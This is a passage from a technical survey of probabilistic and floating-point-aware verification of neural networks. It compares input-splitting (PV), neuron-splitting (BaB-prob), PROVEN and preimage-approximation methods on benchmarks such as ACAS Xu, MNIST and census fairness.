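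CROWN, whose bounds are looser, could not certify any of the darkened MNIST images, so this attack had no false proof to exploit. Jia and Rinard did fool CROWN with a network they built for the purpose.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, asked whether loose bounds are enough to prevent false certificates. He attacked the formally verified certifier by Tobler and colleagues, whose bounds tend to be very loose. He found false certificates for all three of its image classifiers, but only for tiny changes to the input, between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6 in 32-bit arithmetic and between 0.0004 and 0.009 in 16-bit arithmetic. At the radii used in practice for these networks, such as 0.3 for MNIST, a search among ordinary images found no false certificate for any test image.

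That reassurance depends on the weights. Murray added a million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and adjusted the output layer to subtract the effect. In real arithmetic the two changes almost exactly cancel, so the certifier did not detect them. In 32-bit arithmetic, the large numbers cause large rounding errors that remain after the subtraction. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but 24 of its 9,549 certificates at radius 0.3 were demonstrably false. The same change to a CIFAR-10 network made at least 7.9% of its certificates false.

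To exclude such cases, Murray bounds the difference between the executed margin and the ideal one. The bound builds up layer by layer. If D is a bound on the error in a layer's inputs and r a bound on their size, the error in its outputs is at most

α × D + β(r).

Here α is roughly the largest factor by which the layer's weights can stretch a vector, and β(r) accounts for the new rounding errors in the layer, which grow with the size of the numbers it handles. The first layer starts with D = 0. A similar formula for the difference between two scores then gives a bound E on the error in the margin.

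This number limits how much refinement can help. A box is decided for the deployed network only if the bounds on g exclude the whole range from −E to E, not just zero. E depends on the size of the inputs, so, like the padding η in the example of ties, it does not shrink to zero as the boxes shrink. Even with perfect bounds on g, the undecided mass cannot fall below P(|g| ≤ E), the probability of the critical interval.

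On the unit square with g = x1 + x2 − 1, this floor is about 2E. In 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, the sum of two representable inputs is off by at most 0.0005, so the floor is about 0.001. In real arithmetic, a grid with 1,000 boxes per side already has an undecided mass of 0.001, so finer grids help little. In 32-bit arithmetic, the floor is about 10^−7, and the analysis would need millions of boxes along the diagonal to reach it. For a program with few inputs and 32-bit numbers, the analysis will usually run out of time long before rounding matters.

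For deep networks, the provable floor can be much higher than the real one because the formula assumes the worst case at every layer. The share of test images that Murray's certifier can certify falls only from 95.74% to 95.50% on MNIST, but from 46.12% to 18.90% on CIFAR-10. Also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring how far the two runs differ raises the CIFAR-10 share to 32.95%. Linear bound propagation can do worse. GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors that accounts for rounding, certified almost nothing in 32-bit arithmetic on four of the five networks that Murray tried.

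An analysis could avoid this floor by reasoning about the floating-point code itself, without a margin of error around an ideal network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the rounding behavior it would have to handle. The activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), always increases with x in real arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, it equals 0.9375 at 15 but is slightly lower at an input about 0.000003 higher. A program that tests whether SoftSign is at least 0.9375 would therefore switch branches twice or more around 15, where the ideal program switches once.

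General-purpose software verifiers can in principle analyze such details exactly. Manino and colleagues ran eight of them on 912 small programs with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave a correct answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, and they could not reliably check more than one layer of a network at a time.

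## Experiments that split the input space of a network

Verifiers that treat a network as a function on real numbers, ignoring rounding, can handle much larger networks than general software verifiers. Researchers have used them to measure how much probability mass remains undecided for trained networks with up to nine inputs. These experiments cover only the network, not a whole program that branches on it.

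### The PV algorithm

PV, short for "probabilistic verification", is the method by Boetius and colleagues whose completeness theorem requires the cuts to keep shrinking every side. It splits the input space, whereas BaB-prob by Wang and Tsiotras splits on hidden neurons. PV keeps a list of undecided boxes and a pair of bounds on the probability that g ≥ 0. At the start, the list contains a single box, the whole input space, and the bounds are 0 and 1. Each round then goes as follows:

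1. Take the undecided boxes with the largest probability, as many as the computer can process at once.
2. Bound g on each of them with CROWN.
3. If the lower bound on g is at least zero, add the box's probability to the lower bound on the answer. If the upper bound on g is below zero, subtract the box's probability from the upper bound on the answer. Either way, drop the box from the list.
4. Cut each remaining box in two along one input, and return both pieces to the list.

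The two bounds always differ by exactly the undecided mass, so a user can stop after any round and still have a sound interval.

In the braking program, PV would bound the probability that the car brakes, which is 7/18, or about 0.389. The table assumes that each round processes every undecided box and cuts its longest side, or the speed side if the sides are equal.

| Round | Boxes bounded | Still undecided | Bounds on the braking probability |
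|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | [0, 1] |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | [0, 1] |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | [0, 0.75] |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | [0.125, 0.75] |
| 5 | 10 | 7 | [0.1875, 0.625] |

The first box to be decided covers distances above 30 meters and speeds below 15 m/s, where the label is always "clear". It holds a quarter of the probability, so the upper bound drops to 0.75.

PV can also prove statements that combine several probabilities, such as a ratio of acceptance rates. It runs one copy of the procedure for each probability and combines the current bounds by interval arithmetic after every round. Suppose the bounds show that a network accepts between 28% and 34% of one group and between 30% and 35% of another. The ratio of the two rates is then at least 0.28/0.35 = 0.8, so PV can stop if the requirement is 80%, even though both rates are uncertain by five or six percentage points. A short running time on such a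 question therefore doesn't mean that little undecided mass was left.

### Choosing where to cut

BaBSB, the splitting rule that worked best in PV's experiments, tries a cut along each input and computes rough bounds on both halves by interval arithmetic. It picks the input whose cut produces the half closest to being decided, or decided by the widest margin. The slower CROWN method then bounds only the pieces of the chosen cut.

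In the box with speeds from 15 to 30 m/s and distances from 15 to 30 meters, the sides are equally long, so the longest-side rule doesn't determine which one to cut. Cutting at a distance of 22.5 meters leaves both halves undecided, because the margin can be as low as −2.5 on the nearer half and as high as 27.5 on the farther half. Cutting at a speed of 22.5 m/s decides the faster half, where the margin is at least 5, so BaBSB cuts the speed.

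PV cuts an unbounded input at 0 and then at 1, 2, 4 and so on, so it never has to leave out the tails of a Gaussian. For a categorical input such as marital status, it separates one value from all the others. When Gaussian inputs are correlated, the probability of a box no longer has a simple formula, so PV rewrites them as a linear function of independent ones and puts this function in front of the network as an extra layer.

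CROWN can give a smaller box looser bounds than a larger box that contains it. Boetius and colleagues give the example of a single ReLU. For inputs in [−3, 2], CROWN uses the lower line 0, so the lower bound is 0. For inputs in [−1, 2], it uses the line x, and the lower bound falls to −1. Cutting a box can therefore sometimes worsen the bounds on a piece, but it cannot widen PV's interval, because PV never reopens a decided box. PV's interval is not quite rigorous in practice, because the implementation ignores floating-point errors when it computes and adds probabilities.

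### FairSquare and SpaceScanner

Two earlier tools divide the input space differently. FairSquare (Albarghouthi et al., 2017), a fairness verifier, also uses boxes but refines them with an SMT solver. PV takes its rule of choosing the most probable boxes from FairSquare. SpaceScanner (Converse et al., 2020) divides the input space into polytopes. It finds them by concolic execution, which runs a program on a concrete input and records the conditions that determined its path.

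The FairSquare benchmark has 18 problems about networks that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The networks are tiny, with two or three inputs and one or two hidden neurons. Boetius and colleagues ran PV and the FairSquare tool on the same computer with a limit of 15 minutes. PV solved all 18 problems, and FairSquare solved 14. On those 14, the median time was 4 seconds for PV and 44 seconds for FairSquare. PV took at most 56 seconds on the other four.

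The benchmark's input distributions allow impossible values, such as negative ages. When Boetius and colleagues restricted them to realistic ranges, PV found three cases in which a network that had passed as fair was unfair. Most problems became easier, but PV still had no answer after 15 minutes for the one that had taken 56 seconds. They attribute this to the network's intricate boundary in a region that holds much more probability once the impossible values are gone.

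The comparison with SpaceScanner uses a network from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. The system consists of 45 networks, each with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. Each network scores five pieces of advice, "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. The experiment takes 25 reference inputs, varies two of the five numbers in each by up to 5% of their range, and bounds the probability of each piece of advice. PV took 21 seconds per problem on average, with a median of 6 and a maximum of 209. Boetius and colleagues had reported an average of 18 seconds in the first version of their paper. Converse and colleagues reported 33 minutes for SpaceScanner.

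The difference is large, but the tools did not solve the same problems. SpaceScanner's code is not public, so its time comes from the 2020 paper, and PV's reference inputs are a new random sample. PV ran on weaker hardware, a four-core processor from 2013. The experiment also varies only two inputs, so it avoids most of the growth in the number of boxes that occurs in higher dimensions.

### Width against computing time

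In another ACAS Xu experiment, all five inputs vary. The aircraft receiving advice is fast, and the other aircraft is slow and far away. In this situation, "clear of conflict" should not be the least recommended advice, which is the one with the highest score. Boetius and colleagues bound the share of inputs that violate this property under a uniform distribution. The exact rates come from ProVe_SLR, a tool for the counting problem that Marzari and colleagues proved #P-complete. The table gives the width of PV's interval in percentage points.

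| Network | Exact rate (time) | PV's width after 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-3 | 1.43% (8 h 46 min) | 2.75 | 1.65 | 0.63 |
| 4-9 | 0.15% (12 h 21 min) | 3.31 | 1.55 | 0.21 |
| 5-8 | 2.20% (4 h 35 min) | 3.23 | 1.55 | 0.60 |

Between one minute and one hour, the width shrank by a factor of 2.6 for networks 4-3 and 5-8, close to the factor of about 2.8 predicted by the growth law for smooth boundaries. Under that law, with five inputs, the number of boxes grows as the fourth power of the improvement, so 60 times as much work should reduce the width by the fourth root of 60. For network 4-9, the width shrank by a factor of 7.4. At the predicted rate, reducing the width for network 4-3 to a tenth of its one-hour value would take about 10,000 hours. Exact counting finished in under nine hours because it counts a finite number of rounded inputs, and it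 ran on a newer computer with a graphics processor.

An hour of computing was enough to prove that the violation rate of network 4-9 lies between 0.08% and 0.29%. This interval is narrow in absolute terms, but the upper bound is more than three times the lower one.

These three networks are not typical. On two of them, PV's sound upper bound after ten seconds was lower than the upper bound that ε-ProVe, a sampling method, gave with 99.9% confidence after about a minute. But PV was both faster and tighter than ε-ProVe on only 13 of the 36 networks to which the property applies.

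### Census data with one to eight inputs

Boetius and colleagues built a benchmark, MiniACSIncome, to test how PV performs as the number of inputs grows. It uses US census data to check whether a network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 treats men and women alike. The smallest version has sex as its only input. Larger versions add class of work, education, weekly hours, marital status, race, relationship and age, in that order. Each network has one layer of ten neurons.

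All these inputs take a limited number of values, so one could run the network on every combination. Four inputs have 38,000 combinations, and eight have 2.4 billion. Trying them all was faster than PV for up to three inputs and slower beyond that. PV solved every version with up to seven inputs in less than 30 minutes but reached the one-hour time limit with eight.

The benchmark is easier than one with continuous inputs for two reasons. First, repeated cuts eventually produce boxes that contain a single combination, on which the bounds are exact, so the number of boxes is limited. Second, PV can stop once it has determined whether the ratio meets the threshold.

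Boetius and colleagues also varied the size of the four-input network, up to 10,000 neurons in one layer or ten layers of ten. The running time hardly changed. They had not expected this, but they note that the larger networks were no better at the task and may have had equally simple boundaries. For methods that split the input space, the number of neurons seems to affect running time mainly by changing how complex the boundary is and how loose the bounds are.

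### Fitting the cuts to samples

PV cuts a continuous input in the middle, wherever the boundary happens to be. Li and colleagues place the cuts where samples suggest that the boundary runs. Like PV, their method repeatedly takes the most probable undecided box, but it then divides the box into many pieces at once:

1. Draw random points in the box, some from the input distribution and some uniformly, and run the network on them.
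2. If the points include both safe and unsafe outputs, draw new ones and keep mainly those whose outputs are close to the boundary. The probability of keeping a point falls exponentially with its rank when the points are sorted by this distance.
3. Fit a regression tree to the points. A regression tree predicts a number by asking a series of questions such as "is x1 below 0.3?", so the inputs that end at the same leaf form a box.
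4. Bound the network on every leaf with CROWN, and return the undecided leaves to the list.

To choose each cut, the tree minimizes

(Var(left) × n(left) + Var(right) × n(right)) / L^α,

where Var is the variance of the outputs on each side, n is the number of points there, and L measures how widely the points are spread along the input to be cut. The numerator is small when each side contains similar outputs. Dividing by L^α favors cuts across long sides, which keeps the boxes from becoming too thin. The samples affect only where the cuts go, and CROWN still has to prove the label on each leaf, so a misleading sample can waste time but cannot make the bounds wrong.

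Suppose an input x1 is uniform on [0, 1] and the boundary is at x1 = 0.302. Two cuts, at 0.30 and 0.31, leave 1% of the probability mass undecided, while repeated halving needs seven cuts to get below 1%. The advantage over halving is greatest when the boundary is perpendicular to an axis, because no single cut at a fixed value of one input can follow a slanted boundary.

### Undecided mass on ACAS Xu and a rocket lander

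Li and colleagues tested their method with Gaussian inputs on nine ACAS Xu networks and on nine imitations of them that use tanh, a smooth activation function. They also tested it on a controller that lands a simulated rocket. The controller has nine inputs, and the safety properties require it to steer against a dangerous tilt. The comparison includes ProbStar, a tool that enumerates the linear pieces of ReLU networks, and plain bisection of the longest side. The table shows the range of the undecided mass at the end of the runs.

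| Networks | Inputs | Li and colleagues | ProbStar | Bisection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, nine networks | 5 | 0.015–0.076 | 0.046–0.120 | no result within two hours |
| ACAS Xu imitations with tanh | 5 | 0.014–0.078 | cannot handle tanh | 0.016–0.232 |
| Rocket lander, four cases | 9 | 0.08–0.65 | 0.36–0.83 | not tried |

Li and colleagues' method left less undecided than ProbStar in every case. On ACAS Xu it took between 47 seconds and six and a half minutes with parallel computing, while ProbStar took between two and a half and twelve and a half minutes. Only their tool could use the graphics processor, but it was also faster when neither tool ran in parallel.

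These numbers are not a continuation of the PV table for ACAS Xu. PV's experiment used uniform inputs and counted a violation when "clear of conflict" had the highest score, whereas Li and colleagues count one when it has the lowest score, meaning the network recommends it.

ProbStar's intervals are wider overall, but its upper bound on the probability of safety is lower in eight of the nine ACAS Xu cases. For network 1-6, Li and colleagues obtain [0.985, 1.000] and ProbStar obtains [0.934, 0.997]. If both are sound, the true probability lies in [0.985, 0.997], which is narrower than either interval. Someone who only needs an upper limit on the probability of unsafe behavior would still prefer Li and colleagues' method, because its lower bound on safety is higher for all nine networks.

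#### The stopping rule

The published algorithm stops when the total undecided mass falls below a threshold. The experiments use a weaker rule that stops a run once no single undecided box has a probability above the threshold, which is 0.00001 for ACAS Xu. The undecided mass of 0.0153 left for network 1-6 must therefore be spread over more than 1,500 boxes, and the 0.0763 left for network 3-7 over more than 7,600.

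Lowering the threshold would reduce the undecided mass only slowly. In five dimensions, a box of side h has a probability proportional to h^5, while the undecided mass is proportional to h, so the undecided mass scales as the fifth root of the threshold. Dividing the threshold by ten would reduce the undecided mass from 0.0153 to about 0.0097 and require more than six times as many boxes.

For the rocket lander, the threshold is 0.001, and the parallel runs ended after 13 to 34 seconds. The worst result, 0.65, means the analysis settled only about a third of the probability. More time would have improved this, but probably not by much. With nine inputs, even a threshold a thousand times as strict would only roughly halve the undecided mass, assuming the growth law holds for such large boxes.

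#### Tuning and baselines

Li and colleagues chose the settings for ACAS Xu by trying 250 combinations on network 1-6, which is also one of the nine test networks. Their method leaves the least undecided mass on that network, about a quarter of what ProbStar leaves. Its advantage is smaller on the other eight networks, where ProbStar leaves between 1.1 and 2.6 times as much. They also tuned the rocket lander's settings on one of its four test cases, but the result for that case does not stand out from the other three.

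The bisection baseline is also weaker than PV. Li and colleagues present it as Boetius and colleagues' method, but it always cuts the longest side, while PV's own experiments used BaBSB. The results therefore do not show whether fitted cuts beat PV with BaBSB.

Li and colleagues also measured the effect of the cuts separately from the rest of the program. When their own tool cut only the longest side, it left an average of 0.065 undecided on ACAS Xu and finished in under five minutes, so the cutting rule alone probably does not explain why separate bisection failed to finish in two hours. With fitted cuts, the average fell to between 0.034 and 0.037, depending on how the tool mixed the two kinds of samples. On the rocket lander, fitted cuts reduced the average from about 0.92 to between 0.24 and 0.33. The settings used for the main ACAS Xu results averaged 0.050 there but 0.037 in these tests,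 so the two sets of runs cannot be identical.

The best time to start fitting the cuts differed between benchmarks. On ACAS Xu, cutting the longest side first and switching to fitted cuts later worked best. Fitting from the start left 0.061 undecided, hardly better than never fitting. On the rocket lander, only fitting from the start helped, and every later switch left 0.92 undecided. Li and colleagues suggest that early longest-side cuts give the five-dimensional boxes a good shape for CROWN but achieve little in nine dimensions. A user with a new network would not know in advance which schedule to choose.

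### Boxes that the boundary barely touches

Li and colleagues observed that some boxes overlap the boundary only slightly but still take many splits to resolve. A small error in a fitted cut can produce such a box. In the example with the boundary at 0.302, everything to the left of the cut at 0.30 is decided, but the piece from 0.30 to 1, which holds 70% of the probability, remains undecided because of a strip 0.002 wide.

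Cutting the longest side produces many more boxes when the network has more inputs. Suppose a boundary in the five-dimensional unit cube runs parallel to one face at a distance of 0.01. To isolate a layer 1/64 thick along that face, the rule has to halve all five sides six times, which splits the layer into 64^4, or nearly 17 million, undecided boxes. A single cut at a distance of 0.011 from the face would leave one undecided box with less mass than that layer.

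Li and colleagues propose shrinking such boxes directly, but have not yet developed a method for it. Linear bounds already contain some of the information needed to do this. In the braking program, for speeds from 5 to 15, they give g ≤ v + 5 − d, which is negative at all of these speeds when d exceeds 20. For a box with distances from 12 to 60 meters, one cut at 20 therefore decides five sixths of the box, while halving the distance range twice, at 36 and 24 meters, decides only three quarters.

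### What 5% undecided mass does to a collision bound

Suppose a program queries ACAS Xu network 3-1 for advice, and a collision follows with probability 0.01 if the output satisfies the safety property and 0.71 if it doesn't. These probabilities differ by 0.7, so if inputs with a total probability of 0.05 remain undecided, the interval bounding the collision probability is 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035 wide.

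The measured bounds on the probability of a safe output are 0.9233 and 0.9721, so the undecided mass is 0.0487. The program's collision probability is 0.71 minus 0.7 times the probability of a safe output, so it is between 3.0% and 6.4%. The analysis therefore proves that the collision probability is below 10%, but it cannot determine whether it is below 5%, even though it has decided 95% of the inputs.

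The undecided mass matters this much because collisions are rare in the branch that nearly all runs take. Narrowing the interval to a tenth of its width would require reducing the undecided mass to about 0.005. The run ended with at least 4,800 undecided boxes. Under the growth law for five inputs, this narrowing would multiply that number by 10,000, to about 48 million.

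## Experiments that split on hidden neurons

Input splitting becomes impractical when a network has many inputs, because the number of boxes grows too large. BaB-prob splits on hidden neurons instead. Each split fixes the sign of one ReLU's input, so linear bound propagation no longer has to approximate that ReLU. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) describes this as far more efficient than input splitting for ordinary verification (proving a property for every input) when there are many inputs. The experiments below test whether it is also more efficient for bounding probabilities.

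### Two neurons by hand

Let x1 and x2 be uniform on [−1, 1], and let the margin be

g = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) − 1.

The input of each neuron ranges over [−2, 2], so each ReLU(z) lies between the lines z and z/2 + 1. Substituting these lines gives

2x1 − 1 ≤ g ≤ x1 + 1.

The lower bound is positive when x1 > 0.5, which has probability 0.25. The upper bound is positive on the whole square except one edge. The probability that g > 0 is therefore between 0.25 and 1. PV, the input-splitting method, would have only [0, 1] at this point, because it adds none of an undecided box's probability to the lower bound and all of it to the upper bound.

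Splitting on the first neuron gives two cases:

- If x1 + x2 ≥ 0, the first ReLU equals x1 + x2, so 2x1 − 1 ≤ g ≤ 1.5x1 + 0.5x2. The probability of being in this case with g > 0 is between 0.219 and 0.417.
- If x1 + x2 < 0, the first ReLU is zero, so x1 − x2 − 1 ≤ g ≤ (x1 − x2)/2. The probability of being in this case with g > 0 is between 0.0625 and 0.25.

The bounds for the two cases add up to [0.281, 0.667]. The first case has the larger gap between its bounds, so the analysis next splits it on the second neuron. Both ReLUs are then linear in each resulting part, and the bounds for the first case are exact. One more split makes the bounds for the other case exact too.

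| Cases | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no split) | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.281 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.3125 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 |

The exact answer is 5/16. The pieces here are polygons with slanted sides, and with more inputs they become polytopes.

### PROVEN: linear bounds without splitting

*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the calculation in the table's first row. If a linear function lies below g everywhere in a region, the probability that this function is positive is a lower bound on the probability that g is positive. A linear function above g gives an upper bound in the same way.

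The benefit over worst-case analysis is greatest when the inputs vary independently. Suppose the noise on each input is symmetric and at most ε in size, and the lower linear function has weights A_i and the value μ at the original input. A worst-case proof needs μ to exceed ε times the sum of the |A_i|, as if all inputs moved in the worst direction together. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent variables, shows that when μ is positive the function stays positive with probability at least

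1 − exp(−μ² / (2ε² × sum of A_i²)).

For 784 equal weights of size A, the worst case requires μ to be 784εA. A probability of 99.99% requires only about 120εA.

The measured gains were smaller, probably because linear bounds loosen as the region grows. By requiring the guarantee to hold with probability 99.99% instead of 100%, Weng and colleagues certified a noise radius 76% larger than CROWN's on a two-layer MNIST network, but only 11% larger on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. They call the 99.99% a confidence level, but it is a probability over the noise and involves no sampling.

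Their formulas for Gaussian noise are approximations, because the linear bounds hold only inside a bounded region and Gaussian noise can fall outside it. To keep most of the noise inside, they limit each pixel's standard deviation to a third of the worst-case radius. At that limit, the noise on one pixel stays within the radius in 99.7% of draws, but the noise on all 784 independent pixels does so in only about 12%.

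PROVEN also has no way to narrow an interval that is too wide. Wang and Tsiotras compared the methods on 60 small random networks, checking for each whether a probability reached a threshold. PROVEN settled nine cases, while PV and BaB-prob settled all 60, and their answers agreed with a reference computed by sampling.

### How BaB-prob chooses its splits

BaB-prob starts from PROVEN's interval and refines it:

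1. Add up the lower bounds and the upper bounds over all cases. Stop if the totals settle whether the probability reaches the threshold.
2. Take the case with the largest gap between its bounds.
3. Choose a neuron in that case whose sign is still uncertain, and create one case for each sign.
4. Compute new linear bounds on g and on the inputs of the hidden neurons, and from these the two probabilities for each new case.

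In a network with several hidden layers, the border between two cases is usually not flat, because a later neuron's input is a nonlinear function of the network's inputs. BaB-prob therefore encloses each case between two polytopes. For the lower bound on the probability, it counts only points where the linear bounds prove that every split neuron has the sign required by the case and that g is positive. For the upper bound, it counts every point where the linear bounds don't rule this out.

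To see what this costs, add a second-layer neuron to the example, with input w = ReLU(x1 + x2) − 0.5. Before any split, the linear bounds are

x1 + x2 − 0.5 ≤ w ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 0.5.

The bounds on w don't determine its sign when x1 + x2 lies between −1 and 0.5, which has a probability of about 0.59. Wang and Tsiotras call this probability the neuron's uncertainty level. If BaB-prob split on w first, the lower probabilities would leave these points out of both cases, while the upper probabilities could include them in both. Splitting on x1 + x2 first makes w exactly linear in each case, so its uncertainty level drops to zero.

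One variant, BaB-prob-ordered, goes through the layers from first to last, so it only splits on neurons with an uncertainty level of zero. The other, BaB+BaBSR-prob, ranks neurons by a score used in ordinary verification that estimates how much splitting on a neuron would raise the lower bound on g. It splits on the highest-ranked neuron whose uncertainty level is at most 0.01.

Which variant does better depends on the network. On fully connected MNIST networks with ten hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, the ordered variant settled 57% of the problems and the ranked variant settled 20%. On convolutional networks, the ranked variant did better and needed up to a hundred times fewer splits. A convolutional layer can have tens of thousands of neurons, so splitting them in order may spend many splits on neurons that hardly affect g.

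### Neuron splitting against input splitting

Each problem in the main experiments is to decide whether g stays positive with probability at least 0.95 when Gaussian noise is added to an input. For the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the inputs are correctly classified images. The time limit is 120 seconds. Wang and Tsiotras also used networks from VNN-COMP 2025, a competition for neural network verifiers, and scaled the noise to the input ranges in the original problems. The table shows the share of problems each method settled. For BaB-prob, it shows the better variant on each benchmark.

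| Benchmark | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control tasks (cersyve) | 2–5 | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| linearizenn | 4 | 20% | 100% | 95% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |
| Text classification (safenlp) | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99.8% |
| MNIST networks (relusplitter) | 784 | 19% | 19% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 49% | 7% | 57% |

Input splitting does much better than neuron splitting on ACAS Xu, but much worse on problems with 30 or more inputs. Neuron splitting also settled all the control tasks, even though they have few inputs. The number of inputs limits PV, while BaB-prob depends more on how many neurons can change sign within the noise. That may be many neurons on ACAS Xu, where each network has 300 hidden neurons and some problems cover a whole class of traffic situations.

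On CIFAR-100, PROVEN settled 49% without splitting, so most of BaB-prob's lead over PV there probably comes from how it uses the linear bounds rather than from how it splits. PV uses only the bounds' extreme values on each box and counts none of a box's probability until the box is decided. PROVEN and BaB-prob also count the part of an undecided region where a linear bound proves the sign of g. A method that splits inputs could do the same, but the experiments did not include one. On the text and MNIST networks, PROVEN did poorly, and the neuron splits accounted for BaB-prob's better results.

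Small batches may also have hurt PV's results, because PV benefits from bounding many boxes in parallel. Both methods processed only eight pieces at a time on most of these benchmarks, although Wang and Tsiotras had used batches of 16,384 for the small random networks. Larger batches would probably have raised PV's success rate on the text networks, but with thousands of inputs they could hardly have made up for the growth in the number of boxes.

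#### What counts as success

A method succeeds if its interval lies entirely on one side of the threshold, however wide the interval is. For example, [0.951, 1] counts as a success, while the much narrower [0.949, 0.951] counts as a failure. The success rates therefore don't measure how much undecided mass remained.

For the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks that Wang and Tsiotras trained themselves, g compares the correct class with only one other class, chosen at random. A program that branches on the label needs the correct class to score higher than all nine others. If each of the nine comparisons holds with probability at least 0.95, the union bound guarantees only a probability of at least 0.55 that all nine hold.

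The noise in these image problems is also local. For MNIST, 99.7% of it falls within a ball of radius 0.02 around the image. Most neurons keep their sign in such a small region, so there are few cases. But a program's inputs range over their whole distribution. The braking program draws speeds from 0 to 30 m/s, and a larger network for the same task would probably have many neurons that change sign somewhere in that range. High success rates on local noise may therefore be a poor guide to how neuron splitting would perform on a whole program.

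### Probabilities estimated by sampling

For Gaussian inputs and a single linear condition, one evaluation of the normal distribution function gives the probability that the condition holds. Each split adds another condition, and the probability that many of them hold at once has no simple formula.

Wang and Tsiotras' certificates are statistical for this reason. They estimated each probability from 100,000 random samples and continued each run until the confidence in its verdict reached 99.99% or time ran out.

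This confidence requires only a small margin. By their formula, an estimated lower bound of 0.953 confirms a threshold of 0.95 if it comes from a single case. If it is the sum of estimates for many small cases, it may have to reach about 0.963, because the errors of the separate estimates add up.

The stated confidence may be slightly too high. The formula assumes a single comparison with the threshold, at the end, whereas BaB-prob compares after every split and stops when the estimates are sufficient for a verdict. Repeated comparisons increase the chance of a wrong verdict. The formula also uses estimated probabilities where the underlying inequality requires the true ones.

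To get a sound interval, an analysis could fill each polytope with boxes and add up their exact probabilities. This is practical with few inputs, but with many inputs the number of boxes grows in the way neuron splitting was meant to avoid.

### Inner and outer approximations of a class

Bounding the crash probability in the braking program requires knowing which inputs make the car brake, not just how often it brakes. The preimage of a class is the set of inputs that the network assigns to that class. An inner approximation of the preimage contains only inputs that certainly receive the class, and an outer approximation contains all inputs that might. The undecided mass is the probability that an input falls in the outer approximation but not the inner one.

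*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) builds inner and outer approximations from linear bounds. The inner polytope contains the points where the lower bounds prove that the class beats every other class. The outer polytope contains the points where the upper bounds don't rule this out. The method can refine both by splitting inputs or neurons, and it adjusts the slopes of the linear bounds to enlarge the inner polytopes or shrink the outer ones. Ordinary verifiers adjust the slopes to improve the worst-case value of g, which doesn't necessarily enlarge the region they can decide.

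Coverage measures the quality of an approximation as its volume divided by the volume of the true preimage. In the two-neuron example, coverage starts at 0.8 for the inner approximation and 3.2 for the outer one, and the splits bring both to 1.

In one test, a network with two inputs and 20 hidden neurons assigns positions in a square to four parking lots. For each lot, three or four polytopes gave an inner coverage of 0.92 to 0.96 and an outer coverage of 1.06 to 1.10. Each approximation took little more than a second, while computing the exact preimage took more than 50 minutes. The first lot covers a quarter of the square, and its coverages are 0.957 and 1.092. If positions are uniformly distributed, the undecided mass is therefore about 0.25 × (1.092 − 0.957), or 3.4%.

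Zhang and colleagues found that input splitting works well when there are few inputs, but that neuron splitting is necessary when there are many. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) improved the neuron-splitting version, mainly by choosing neurons according to how loose their linear bounds are, whereas the original rule preferred neurons that divide the sampled inputs evenly. The next table gives the results for three simulated control tasks with a ten-minute limit. Runs stopped early if they reached an inner coverage of 0.75 or an outer coverage of 1.25.

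| Task | Inner, original | Inner, improved | Outer, improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 0.49 | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| Cart and pole | 0.27 | 0.78 | 1.24 |
| Aircraft formation (dubinsrejoin) | 0.00 | 0.47 | 1.24 |

The improved method reached the inner target within about half a minute on the first two tasks. On the third, it used nearly all of its ten minutes, and the undecided region was still about three quarters as large as the preimage. Outer approximations took a few seconds. An outer approximation alone gives an upper bound on the probability of a dangerous class, so the slower inner approximation may sometimes be unnecessary.

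Björklund and colleagues also compared their method with PV on traffic signs partly covered by a patch. Every color pattern in the patch is equally likely, unlike in BaB-prob's image tests, which used local noise. The rest of the image stays fixed. The patches range from 3 by 3 to 6 by 6 pixels, which gives 27 to 108 inputs. Among the problems that needed at least one split, neuron splitting reached an inner coverage of 0.9 within ten minutes in 79% of cases for a fully connected network and 68% for a convolutional one. PV did so in 4% and 5% of cases, respectively.

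Another of their experiments is closer to a whole program, because its inputs follow a distribution over a population. The network has five inputs and 15 hidden neurons, and predicts whether a person has a high income. The bounds on the probability of that prediction were:

| Group | Neuron splitting (about 35 seconds) | PV (10 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Women | [0.511, 0.532] | [0.464, 0.554] |
| Men | [0.669, 0.685] | [0.633, 0.708] |

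Neuron splitting gave much narrower intervals even with only five inputs, the same number as in ACAS Xu. There were far fewer cases to consider because the network had 15 neurons instead of 300.

But the ends of the neuron-splitting intervals are averages of sampled estimates. For women, the upper end had a standard deviation of 0.029 across runs, more than the width of the interval. The method samples uniformly and then weights the samples by the population's distribution, which reduced the effective sample size to only 4% to 7% of the number drawn.

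In a smaller network with two hidden neurons, splitting both neurons removes all the undecided mass. The method estimated a probability of 0.695 for men, which lies outside PV's interval of [0.678, 0.688]. The difference is within the spread between runs, but it is about as large as the width of PV's interval.

*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) points out that the number of splits can grow exponentially in the worst case, whether a method splits inputs or neurons. It proposes a statistical guarantee instead, under which a set of polytopes meets its coverage target with a probability chosen in advance.

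## Sampling inside the undecided region

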